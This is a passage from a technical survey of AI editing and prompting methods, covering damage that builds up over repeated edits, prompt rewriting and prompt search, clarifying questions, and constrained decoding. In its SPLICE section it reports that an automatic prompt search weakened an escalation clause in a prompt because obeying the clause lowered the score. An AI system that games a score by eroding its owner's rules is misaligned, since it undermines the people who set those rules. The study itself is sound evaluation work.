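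Even an exact change can damage a file with a complicated internal structure. A Word document is a compressed folder of linked XML files. *WordInferBench* (2026) describes agents that unpacked a document, edited one of these files and packed it up again. The software they used sometimes renamed labels in that file while other parts still referred to the old names, and Word then rejected the document or silently dropped the changes. *DocOps* (2026) also found agents that made plausible local edits but broke formulas, heading levels or bookmarks. Comparing the visible text would miss much of this damage.

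An easier measure is to tell the model to preserve what it doesn't need to change. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), this instruction led models with publicly available weights to make fewer unnecessary changes to code and more accurate repairs. A similar instruction seemed to limit models in the rewriting study described earlier. This may be because a bug often has a small, definite fix, while making a passage harder to read can mean changing most of its sentences.

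### Training on long sequences

Dorfman and colleagues' main remedy was to train the editor on its own damaged pictures. This is difficult because the earlier edits could have turned out in many acceptable ways, so there is no single correct picture to compare a later output with. They use a second editor as a teacher. The editor being trained, the student, applies ten edits in turn, each to its own previous output, while the teacher always receives the clean original and all the instructions so far, combined into one request.

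At each turn, the program adds noise to the student's picture. The teacher and a third model, trained to imitate the student, then each estimate how to remove the noise. The difference between their estimates shows how to adjust the student to make its pictures more like the teacher's. When the teacher was given only the student's previous picture and the latest instruction, consistency fell to 2.28, below the untrained editor's 3.03. Good editors preserve the picture they are given, so this teacher probably preserved the accumulated flaws as part of it.

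Training on sequences of five edits improved consistency only about a third as much as training on sequences of ten. The training took only about 4.4 hours on one processor, but the resulting editor still sometimes undid earlier changes. In one case, an instruction to make a hiker smile also removed the sunglasses that a previous edit had added.

Training examples can contain accumulated damage too. Chen, Wang and colleagues reduced this by having a commercial model draw four stages of an editing sequence together on one large canvas, then cutting the canvas into separate images. They trained one copy of an open model on 10,000 eight-edit sequences made this way, and another copy on the same number made one edit at a time. At the eighth edit, the first copy scored 4.44 for consistency and the second 3.84.

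### When no exact comparison is possible

Training makes damage less likely, but it can't guarantee that a particular edit preserved everything it should have. A program can guarantee this for a plain text file by rejecting any change outside the passage the user selected, and for an image by rejecting any change to pixels outside a fixed boundary.

No such check works when an edit should change the whole work. Changing a photograph from noon to dusk alters nearly every pixel, but Taylor should still be recognisable. Making a speech less formal may change most of its sentences but should leave its stories the same. DELEGATE-52 avoids this difficulty by using mostly structured documents and edits that a second instruction can reverse. General-purpose measures of similarity, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, are a poor substitute for its specialised scores, because they explained at most 25 per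 cent of the variation in those scores.

It is not yet known whether an automatic checker could offer a reliable guarantee for open-ended work. Any guarantee would probably have to be statistical. Before each edit, people would list what must be preserved, and researchers would then measure how often the checker missed damage that careful readers or viewers had found. If the checker caught all of 300 randomly chosen cases of damage, the researchers could be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than about 1 per cent of such cases. If an editor caused damage in 10 per cent of edits, the checker would then miss damage in at most about 0.1 per cent of all edits, and in at most about 2 per cent of sequences of 20 edits.

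The cases would have to come from real edits, because artificial errors may be easier to spot, and they would have to include subjects and models that the checker's developers had never used. The checker would also have to accept most good edits, since it could avoid missing any errors by rejecting every edit. If it met both conditions, users could delegate long series of open-ended edits with a known risk. If it missed many more errors on unfamiliar work, people would still have to compare each version with the original.

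## Dynamic prompting: prompts that change during use

Generating again from a revised prompt avoids the damage that builds up when a model keeps copying its own work, because each version starts from the words alone. Dynamic prompting means changing the prompt during use in response to outputs, answers or measured results. It takes four main forms:

| What changes the prompt | What the change responds to |
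|---|---|
| The user | An output they have just seen |
| A hidden rewriter | The user's request, and sometimes the outputs |
| A system that asks questions | The user's answers |
| A search procedure | Scores on a set of test tasks |

A hidden rewriter is a language model that rewrites the user's prompt, usually making it longer, before passing it to the model that produces the output. A rewriter that sees only the original request is a borderline case of dynamic prompting, because the prompt changes but the system has learned nothing new about what the user wants. A template with a blank for the customer's name is not dynamic prompting, because its wording stays the same whatever the model produces.

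### How people adapt to a better model

Part of the benefit of a better model comes from people writing different prompts for it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. Each of 1,893 participants made at least ten attempts to reproduce one of 15 target images. Some used DALL-E 2 and others the more capable DALL-E 3, but they did not know which model they had. A program scored how similar the results were to the target, averaging over ten images per prompt to reduce the effect of luck.

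People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average, which is a modest 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24 per cent longer and just as rich in nouns and adjectives. To separate the model's contribution from the users', the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3. The total gain then splits into two parts:

total gain = (old prompts, new model − old prompts, old model) + (new prompts, new model − old prompts, new model)

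Changing only the model accounted for 0.0084 of the gain, or 51 per cent of the total. People adapting their prompts accounted for the other 0.0079, although this estimate is less certain. The DALL-E 3 group's prompts did not significantly improve results when run on DALL-E 2, so the extra detail helped only with a model that could follow it.

The participants weren't experts and adapted their prompts by trial and error within a single session of about 22 minutes. The better model itself helped weaker performers more, but the benefit of adapting didn't vary detectably with skill. The experiment took place in December 2023 and covered one upgrade of one image model, so the even split may not hold for other models or for text.

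### Hidden rewriting

A third group in the same experiment used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which GPT-4 rewrote every prompt and users were not told. Their advantage over the DALL-E 2 group was only 0.0069, so the rewriting removed 58 per cent of the benefit of the better model. Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. Hidden changes may also make it harder for users to learn from an attempt, because they can't tell whether their own edit or GPT-4's changed the picture.

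Copying a particular image is an unfavourable test for a rewriter that can't see the image. An unrequested stormy sky might please someone who wanted any attractive picture of a lighthouse, but not someone copying a photograph with a clear sky. However, the researchers could only instruct GPT-4 not to change the other DALL-E 3 group's prompts, and it still changed some of them, so the loss from rewriting in this task may be somewhat higher than 58 per cent.

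Rewriting a user's prompt can help because people write short prompts and image models respond better to detailed ones. *MAESTRO* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a studio close-up of an antique book with "knowledge is power" painted on the cover in thick gold brushwork. Google's Imagen 3 failed to paint the phrase correctly from the original prompt. After a language model expanded the prompt, the phrase was right and the book looked older. But the new prompt also specified a mahogany table and a bookshelf full of old volumes, which is a strange background for a studio shot.

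Rewriting helped on *GenOlympiad*, where the requests stated what the result had to contain. It also helped in the test of blind variations on people's first prompts, where Vafa and colleagues used the goal image to pick the best variation. In the DALL-E 3 experiment, by contrast, GPT-4 changed every prompt without knowing the goal, and nothing filtered out its bad changes.

Maestro, a system built by Wan and colleagues, generates a picture, has a language model criticise it, revises the prompt and tries again, producing at most eight pictures. Small departures from the request could accumulate over these rounds. The researchers found that a model might also "correct" a deliberately fantastical request, such as square apples on a tree with circular leaves, because it conflicts with the model's general knowledge.

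Maestro's safeguard turns the user's original prompt into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the book antique?" Before a picture is generated from a revised prompt, a language model checks the prompt against every question and changes only the parts that fail. It repeats this until nothing needs changing or a few rounds have passed. A separate judge compares each new picture with the best one so far, using the user's original prompt, so a bad revision doesn't automatically replace a good picture.

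The check made a modest difference. Maestro scored 5.88 with the check and 5.84 without it, on a scale from −10 to 10 where 10 means an automatic judge always preferred Maestro's picture to one from the user's own prompt. The improvement was larger on a measure of how well pictures matched the prompt, but that measure uses the same sort of questions as the check. The questions also come only from what the user wrote. If someone wanted a plain background and didn't say so, no question would cover it and the check would miss the bookshelf.

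### Searching for a prompt by its scores

Automatic prompt search replaces the user's judgment with a score. It needs a set of example tasks and a way to mark the results, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. A language model proposes a new prompt, the program tests it, keeps it if it does well enough, and repeats. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a version that learns from written feedback as well as scores:

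1. Run a current prompt on a few tasks, recording the model's reasoning, its results and any feedback, such as an error message.
2. Give this record to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
3. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks and discard it unless it scores higher.
4. Score the survivors on a larger set of tasks, choose a prompt to revise next, and start again.

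In step 4, GEPA chooses among the prompts that score best on at least one task, even if their average score is mediocre. Always revising the prompt with the highest average can get the search stuck on one approach. In a comparison on four sets of tasks, always revising the highest-average prompt raised the average score by 6.1 points over the original prompts, while GEPA's strategy raised it by 12.4.

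The resulting prompts can be long and specific. In one system that answered questions requiring two searches, the original prompt for the second search was a single line asking for a query. GEPA's version included instructions to look for whatever the first search had missed. For example, if the first search returned the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the next query should name the region.

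Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, on the model Qwen3 8B. These are the scores on test questions that neither method had used:

| | Original prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
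| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

Reinforcement learning used 24,000 trial runs for each set of tasks, while GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. Much of this difference is probably because an error message may identify the mistake, while a single number at the end of a run gives little information about what went wrong.

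Most of GEPA's average lead comes from the two document tasks, where the model seems to have lacked a good strategy that a few sentences could supply. Reinforcement learning did better on competition mathematics, perhaps because instructions are a poor substitute for practice there, but that test has only 30 problems. The comparison covers one small model and a fixed training budget, so it doesn't show that searching for prompts is generally better than training. It suggests that prompt search is worth trying first when trial runs are expensive or the weights are inaccessible. Prompts can also transfer between models. Prompts GEPA found with Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a model from another company, from 53.0 to 62.0.

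It is less clear how much the repetition adds. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, November 2026) treats many earlier methods as versions of one loop that differ in how they propose prompts and which they keep. It compares its best repeated search with best-of-N, which wrote N new prompts from the original. Repeated search scored 3.7 points higher at grading the sentiment of film reviews. On a set of expert science questions, its 1.3-point lead was within the noise, and on easier science questions all the methods scored within a point of each other. Adding written criticism to best-of-N raised its score on the film reviews by 1.2 to 1.7 points, though again the margins of error overlapped.

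SPLICE also lets the prompt's owner freeze some sections so that the search can't edit them. To test whether freezing matters, Acharya and colleagues added a seven-clause contract to the film-review prompt. One clause required the model to escalate any text containing "film" or "movie" instead of grading it. This applied to 26 per cent of the examples, and obeying it lost points because the score counted only correct grades.

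When the search could edit the contract, its prompts scored about 10 points higher on grading but about 17 points lower on a measure that also counted obedience to the contract. The search left alone the clauses that didn't lower the score. Telling it not to edit the contract didn't protect the escalation clause. Freezing the text preserved the clause's wording, but the model obeyed the clause only 66.8 per cent of the time, compared with 96.5 per cent under the original prompt. Edits to other sections had weakened its effect. A company using such a search would therefore need to test the model's behavior as well as check that the clause is still there.

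Prompt search suits a company that will run the same prompt many times and can score the results. It can also help with a single task if a program can measure success. In an early experiment, Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to write code for a specialised AMD processor. Code that GPT-4o repaired over ten rounds used an average of 4.3 per cent of the chip's capacity for parallel arithmetic, and GEPA's search raised this to 30.5 per cent. A program can't measure the success of a retirement toast in this way, so the system has to get its information from the speaker.

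### Asking the user

Adaptive Prompt Elicitation, or APE, asks about a picture by showing alternatives. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, illustrate it with a hiker who types "an app icon for hiking". The system then works as follows:

1. It lists what the request already specifies. Here that is an icon about hiking, with no style, colour or main object.
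2. A language model writes several complete descriptions that fit the list. The differences between them represent the system's uncertainty about what the user wants.
3. The language model suggests features to ask about, with several options for each, and the program picks the question with the highest expected benefit.
4. The program generates a picture for each option, using the same seed and changing only that feature. The user clicks on one or types a different answer.
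5. The answer joins the list and the process returns to step 2. When the user asks for an image, the language model turns the list into a prompt.

In step 3, the program scores each question by

score = α × *H*, where *H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the estimated probability that the user will choose option *i*. *H* is the entropy of the answer, which is highest when all the options are equally likely. The weight α is an estimate of how much the feature affects whether the user will like the picture.

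Suppose four icons are equally likely to be the one the hiker wants: a mountain in flat colours, a mountain in watercolour, a boot in flat colours, and a boot in flat colours with the club's name on it. As with the four toasts earlier, the uncertainty is 2 bits. Asking "mountain or boot?" splits the four evenly, so *H* is 1 bit, and either answer leaves two icons and 1 bit of uncertainty. If the hiker picks the mountain, a question about style then determines which icon they want.

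Asking about style would split the icons three to one, giving an *H* of only 0.81 bits. If both features have equal weight, the program asks about the mountain and boot first. If style has twice the weight, it scores 1.62 against 1 for the mountain and boot, so the program asks about style first.

To test APE, Wen, Hegemann and colleagues asked 128 people to create a picture of their own choosing, such as a logo or a dream bedroom. Half used APE and half used an ordinary prompt box, and each person had up to 15 minutes. People using APE rated the match between the results and their intentions at 21.8 out of 28, compared with 18.2 for the other group. They requested an average of 4.9 images before they were satisfied, compared with 8.1. The two groups did not differ significantly in how demanding they found the task.

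These results are encouraging because the goals were the participants' own, but the count of images makes APE look better than it should. It leaves out the pictures that illustrated the options, and each person also had to answer about ten or eleven questions. Participants rated only 53 per cent of the questions as useful, and some wanted to skip questions or go back. The ratings came only from the users themselves. The other group had no questions, so the study can't show whether APE's formula chose better questions than a simpler method would.

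Tests with simulated users suggest that asking users questions matters more than the formula for choosing them. On 29 professional design tasks, the average similarity to a reference image was 0.554 with the original prompt and 0.557 after automatic rewriting, which could only guess at unstated details. It was 0.611 when a language model chose its own questions and 0.621 with APE.

The formula assumes that users already know what they want, even if they can't express it, but several participants reported otherwise. One did not realise they cared about lighting until a question showed them the options. APE may therefore also help undecided people, but its options could shape what they decide.

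### Choosing without words

APE can be seen as a menu that the system writes for each request. People typed their own answer only 4.6 per cent of the time, either because the menus usually contained what they wanted or because clicking was easier. The answers also appear in a panel that users can edit before generating an image, which gives them a chance to catch mistakes that they wouldn't have if the rewriting were hidden. One participant said the panel showed that the system had understood the request.

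A control can also bypass the prompt altogether. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PolyGandr*, published in October 2026, describe a tool that displays thousands of generated examples as a map. The user chooses a starting picture and a contrasting pair of examples, then moves a slider. Every picture corresponds to a point in the model's internal space, a list of numbers, and the tool calculates

new point = starting point + α × (positive example − negative example)

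where α is now the position of the slider. To make a face older, the user puts a marker on older faces as the positive example and another on younger faces as the negative one. Nobody has to describe wrinkles or grey hair.

This method can also have side effects. In one demonstration, making a woman look much older also made her look more like a man. As a simplified example, suppose two numbers represent each face, the first for age and the second for how feminine it looks. If the older examples average (8, 3) and the younger ones (2, 5), the difference is (6, −2). Adding half of that difference to a woman at (3, 8) gives (6, 7), which is older but less feminine. Replacing the younger examples with ones that average (2, 3) makes the difference (6, 0), and adding half of it gives (6, 8), which leaves the second number unchanged. The researchers solved the problem in a similar way, by adjusting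 which younger faces contributed to the comparison.

The evidence for PolyGandr consists of demonstrations and one 40-minute session with an engineer who designs structures cut from flat sheets. The engineer found the map useful for exploring different shapes but preferred to edit a promising shape directly. When a design was impossible to build, the tool reported the problem but gave little help in fixing it. With image diffusion models, some adjustments take several seconds to display. Li and colleagues didn't measure whether people reached their goals sooner or more accurately with PolyGandr than with prompts.

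### When a question is worth the interruption

A question is worthwhile if the answer is likely to improve the result by more than it costs the user to give it. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define its value as

value = (expected score of the best output after the answer) − (expected score of the best output now)

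Suppose a prompt doesn't specify whether Taylor's retirement toast is for colleagues or family, and the model assigns colleagues a probability of 60 per cent. The right kind of toast would be worth 10 points to the speaker and the wrong kind 4. Without a clarifying question, the best choice is a toast for colleagues, with an expected score of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. Asking raises the score to 10, a gain of 2.4 points. If the effort of answering is equivalent to losing 1 point, the model should ask.

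Choosing questions only by how much uncertainty they remove can lead to questions whose answers barely matter. Asking whether to print the toast in Arial or Helvetica would provide one bit of information if both answers were equally likely, but it would be worth almost nothing if the speaker would be happy with either. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. APE's weights partly address it, but they don't include the effort of answering.

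Letting the speaker correct the first draft can reverse the decision. If a correction such as "it's for family" takes 2 points off the score, writing immediately has an expected score of 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 9.2, slightly better than the 10 − 1 = 9 for asking first. If the model were about to email the toast to 200 guests, a correction would take off far more points, and asking would be better.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant, REVOIR, that estimates these values by generating possible intents and the answers they would lead to. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. When simulated users could easily correct its answers to ambiguous questions, it often determined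 that asking first had no benefit. Ordinary reasoning models adapted less well, and asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned.

Real people can benefit from better-chosen questions too. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model on image descriptions with some details removed, rewarding it for recovering those details by questioning a simulated user. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained model helped participants match reference images more closely than the original model did, with fewer questions and in less time. But every participant had a target image and had set aside time for the study, so the questions were easy to answer and didn't interrupt anything else.

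How much a question disrupts a person depends on what they are doing when it arrives. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research in which the timing of interruptions affected how well people did their tasks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers one person supervising agents on several tasks. An agent that searches for missing information itself leaves the person free to help the other agents, and an agent that asks can often continue with other work while it waits.

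OpenAI's guidance for its models, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), favours attempting the task and stating any assumptions, unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear. Stating an assumption is often a good compromise, because the user can ignore it if it is right. It works less well when the output is long and the user may not notice the assumption until much later.

It remains unclear whether a system can estimate, before asking a real person a question, how useful the question would be and how disruptive the interruption would be. The agent in *Value of Information* (2026) asks only if the expected benefit exceeds a fixed cost per question, but a fixed cost can't reflect whether someone is idle or in a meeting.

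An experiment could test this with people using an assistant for their own work over several weeks. Whenever the system considered asking a question, it would record its estimates of the benefit and burden of asking, then randomly choose whether to ask, state an assumption or proceed silently. Researchers would measure how satisfied people were with the results, how long they spent on answers and corrections, and how long they took to resume their work. They would simulate costly or irreversible actions so that wrong guesses did no harm. The system would succeed if its estimates predicted when asking was worth the time for new users and tasks. If a simple rule such as "ask only before irreversible actions" did just as well, the estimates would be unnecessary.

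## Constraints: ruling outputs out and optimising within limits

A model may fail to follow a requirement in its prompt, but software can enforce the requirement as a constraint. A hard constraint is a condition every output must meet, such as a valid file format. A soft constraint can be violated, but doing so lowers the output's score.

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, write both kinds in the same way. Each constraint is a function φ that gives every output *x* a number of at least zero, and the system tries to draw outputs with probability

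*g*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × φ(*x*) ÷ *Z*

where *p*(*x*) is the model's own probability for the output and *Z* makes the total 1. A hard constraint gives 1 to allowed outputs and 0 to forbidden ones. A soft constraint can give values in between, so a toast that scores 0.5 becomes half as likely relative to one that scores 1. With several constraints, the program multiplies their values, and a single zero rules the output out.

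Sampling this way keeps outputs close to what the model would normally write. If the aim is to find the best output instead, the general problem is to

maximise E[*r*(*y*)] subject to E[*c*ₖ(*y*)] ≤ *d*ₖ for every *k*, with every *y* in *C*

Here *r* is the reward, each *c*ₖ is another measured quantity, such as formality, and *d*ₖ is its limit. *C* is the set of outputs that meet the hard constraints, and E means the average over the model's outputs.

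### Putting a price on each limit

The Lagrangian method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, turns the limits on averages into prices. It replaces the reward with

*L* = E[*r*(*y*)] − Σₖ λₖ(E[*c*ₖ(*y*)] − *d*ₖ)

where λₖ is the price of exceeding limit *k* by one unit. The program alternates between two steps. It finds the outputs that do best at the current prices, then updates each price:

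new λₖ = the larger of 0 and λₖ + η(E[*c*ₖ(*y*)] − *d*ₖ)

The step size η controls how fast the Lagrange multipliers change. A multiplier rises while outputs violate its limit, stays constant when they meet it exactly, and falls towards zero when they are strictly within it.

Take a user who wants a passage made harder to read but no more formal. In this simplified version the model has three ways to rewrite it, the limit on added formality is 0, and η is 0.3:

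| Rewrite | Grades harder | Points more formal | Score at price 0 | Score at price 0.9 | Score at price 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer words | 6 | 3 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Some of each | 5 | 1 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Longer, chattier sentences | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

At a price of 0, longer words win and exceed the limit by 3 points, so the price rises to 0.9. The mixture then wins but is still 1 point too formal, which raises the price to 1.2. Now the chatty sentences win, and the price stops rising because they meet the limit. (Holding formality exactly fixed would need a second limit against making the text less formal. None of these rewrites would break it, so its price would stay at zero.)

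A developer who chose a penalty of 0.9 in advance would have got the mixture. The Lagrangian method is easier to use because people only have to choose the limit, in units they understand, and the procedure finds the penalty. Giving a quantity no penalty can lead to bad results, as it did when Chang and colleagues left side effects out of a model's training.

The limit applies only to the average, though. If half the rewrites became 2 points more formal and half became 2 points less formal, the average would meet the limit, but every user would get the wrong tone. A user who needs every passage to meet the limit needs a hard constraint.

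### Forbidding tokens one at a time

Constrained decoding enforces a hard constraint while a language model writes. It needs a grammar, which is a set of rules defining the valid outputs. Many programs exchange data in JSON, for example, a format made of labelled fields. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the procedure, which repeats these steps for every token:

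1. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, as usual.
2. A program called an incremental parser reads the text so far and lists the tokens that could still lead to a valid output.
3. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero, which engineers call masking, and scales up the rest until they total 1.
4. It draws a token and adds it to the text.

Suppose an events company's software needs the length of a toast as a whole number, and the model has just written the label "minutes". It gives "two" a probability of 0.6, "2" a probability of 0.3 and "5" a probability of 0.1. The grammar allows only digits here, so the decoder removes "two", and the probabilities of "2" and "5" rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The software can read whichever digit the model picks.

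### How masking distorts the model's preferences

Masking checks only whether a token could lead to a valid output, not how likely it is to do so. Suppose the first token can be A, with a probability of 0.9, or B, with a probability of 0.1. Without masking, only 1 per cent of the outputs that start with A would be valid, compared with 90 per cent of those that start with B. The probability of a valid output is then 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 through A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 through B, so A should start 0.009 ÷ 0.099, or about 9 per cent, of valid outputs. But because both tokens can lead to a valid output, masking leaves their probabilities unchanged and the model picks A 90 per cent of the time. Masking then forces the model into continuations to which it gave very low probability.

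*AdapTrack* (2025) sets out what an undistorted method would do: any two valid outputs should keep the same relative probabilities that the model gave them. To achieve this, the decoder should choose each token *t* with probability proportional to

*P*(*t*) × *c*(*t*)

where *P*(*t*) is the model's probability for the token and *c*(*t*) is the chance that the model would go on to produce a valid output. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, point out that masking in effect replaces *c*(*t*) with 1 whenever it is above zero.

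In their example, they asked the model Mixtral-8x7B for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1, and it complied about 90 per cent of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. With masking, only 30 per cent of strings ended in 1, because the model often began with 0 and the grammar then forced it to write four more 0s.

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, which generates complete outputs without a mask and discards the invalid ones. In the example with A and B, 9.9 per cent of outputs are valid, so it needs about ten attempts per valid output. If only one output in a million were valid, it would need about a million attempts.

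### Looking further ahead

Calculating *c*(*t*) exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation, so practical methods estimate it. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking and refines its estimates with each output. Whenever the mask removes tokens, ASAp records their probability and lowers its estimate of *c* for the path leading there. After it produces 00000 once, its estimate for a first 0 is very low, because almost nothing the model would write after that 0 is valid. Its outputs approach the correct distribution as the number of samples grows.

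That can take a long time. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ASAp with masking on 14 grammars for small logical formulas, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Limited to 100 samples per grammar, ASAp was closer than masking to the correct distribution on only three of the 14. It averaged 16.6 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking. With a full grammar for database queries, ASAp needed about 84 minutes to produce one output.

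Their own method, SHIM, does most of its computation in advance. For each grammar, they generated 1,000 outputs without a mask, noted which were valid, and fitted a small statistical model that estimates *c* from the next token and the parser's position in the grammar. During generation, the decoder multiplies each legal token's probability by this estimate. The simpler of two full versions was closer than masking to the correct distribution on 12 of the 14 grammars. It took 2.5 seconds per output, perhaps because it avoided long forced endings. It also did better on three of four database queries. Each new grammar needs new training, so SHIM suits a company that will use one grammar thousands of times.

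*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) applies sequential Monte Carlo to language models. The method writes several drafts in parallel and replaces unpromising ones with copies of promising ones. Suppose 100 drafts begin under the mask, 90 with A and 10 with B, and the grammar first restricts the model at the second token. After A, only 1 per cent of the model's probability is on legal tokens, and after B, 90 per cent is. The program multiplies each draft's weight by that share, so the A drafts have a total weight of 90 × 0.01 = 0.9 and the B drafts 10 × 0.9 = 9. A's share of the total weight is now 0.9 ÷ 9.9, the correct 9 per cent. The program then draws a new set of drafts according to weight, which drops most of the A drafts and duplicates the B drafts.

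The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as running half-finished code on a test case. Loula and colleagues tried this on data-science programs, database queries, descriptions of goals and designs for molecules. With this method, small open models did better than models more than eight times their size. It beat approaches that checked only finished outputs, while using a fifth to a tenth as many drafts. Correcting the weights, adding the slow checks and redrawing the drafts each helped. The distribution becomes exact only as the number of drafts grows, and each draft requires more computation.

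*GrammarRL* (2026) changes the model instead. It keeps the mask on during reinforcement learning and rewards complete outputs, so the model can learn to avoid tokens that lead to poor endings.

All the methods except the last aim to reproduce the model's own preferences among valid outputs. This helps a user only as far as those preferences are good.

### Do forced formats make models reason worse?

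A required format might also interfere with a model's reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared five models' answers in ordinary text with their answers in JSON and two other formats. On school maths problems, Llama 3 8B scored 75.1 per cent in ordinary text and 48.9 per cent when the prompt specified a JSON schema, which lists the fields an answer must contain. When the task was to join the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 Turbo's strict JSON mode always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model had to answer before reasoning. Strict formats did better on classification, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, probably because they limited the possible answers.

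Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that makes constrained-decoding software. He found that one of the JSON prompts told the model to use a tool without describing the tool or mentioning JSON. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better on all three reasoning tasks with the format enforced than without it, scoring 78 against 77 per cent, 77 against 73, and 44 against 41. The four-point gain was on a letter puzzle with only 150 questions, so it amounts to six answers and could easily be chance. The rerun is good evidence that poor prompts caused much of the original loss, but weak evidence that enforcement improves reasoning. However, dylancastillo.co's *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* reports that a Gemini model tracked objects through a series of swaps correctly 97.2 per cent of the time in ordinary text and 86.2 per cent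 with an enforced schema.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) later measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. It tested six open models on science questions, maths problems and logic puzzles, with answers requested in four formats. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it with a mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 already showed it without the mask.

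*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports the opposite pattern. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies may disagree less than this suggests. On Qwen3-8B, the only model they share, enforcement added about 2 points to the average loss in *The Format Tax*, close to the 1.2 here. Most of the disagreement comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which *The Format Tax* didn't test.

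The complexity of the format matters too. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, used a long schema with fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step. To separate the effect of the format from that of the longer instructions, a third prompt requested the same details in ordinary prose. These are the percentages of hard maths problems solved:

| | Short prompt | Detailed prose | JSON |
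|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick found no loss for Haiku 4.5, but their schema for maths problems had only two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. Much of Haiku's loss in Fan's test came from running out of tokens before finishing. That doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's loss, which remained at 28 points with four times the token allowance. Stronger models may be affected only on problems near the limit of their ability. Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent on competition maths, a difference of 7 problems out of 133.

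The findings are more consistent about the remedy, which is to let the model reason first and format the answer afterwards. In Fan's test, this recovered about 80 per cent of Haiku's loss. In *The Format Tax*, a separate formatting step significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2, though it roughly doubled the number of tokens. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) avoid the second request by letting the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, and masking tokens only after that point.

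Requiring a format can also affect the quality of prose. When GPT-5-nano had to write directly in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, an automatic judge's score for writing quality fell by 4.8 points. The score stayed low when Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick removed the markup before judging, so the writing itself seems to have got worse. Writing first and converting to LaTeX afterwards reduced the loss to 1.5 points.

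### Keeping a picture within limits

A diffusion model has no next token to forbid, because each step adjusts the whole canvas. Guidance pushes every step in a chosen direction. In the most common version, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = *e*₀ + *w*(*e*₁ − *e*₀)

where *e*₁ is the estimate with the prompt, *e*₀ the estimate without it and *w* the strength. If the two estimates for a pixel are 0.6 and 0.4, a strength of 3 gives 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.0. Another version follows the gradient of a score, meaning the direction of change that would raise the score fastest. Guidance is a soft constraint, so it makes the desired property more likely without guaranteeing it. The version with two estimates roughly doubles the computation. As Yan and Cheng point out, guidance also involves a trade-off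 between quality, variety and fidelity to the prompt.

Projection can provide a guarantee. It replaces a picture *x* with the closest picture in the allowed set *C*:

projection of *x* = the *z* in *C* that minimises ‖*z* − *x*‖

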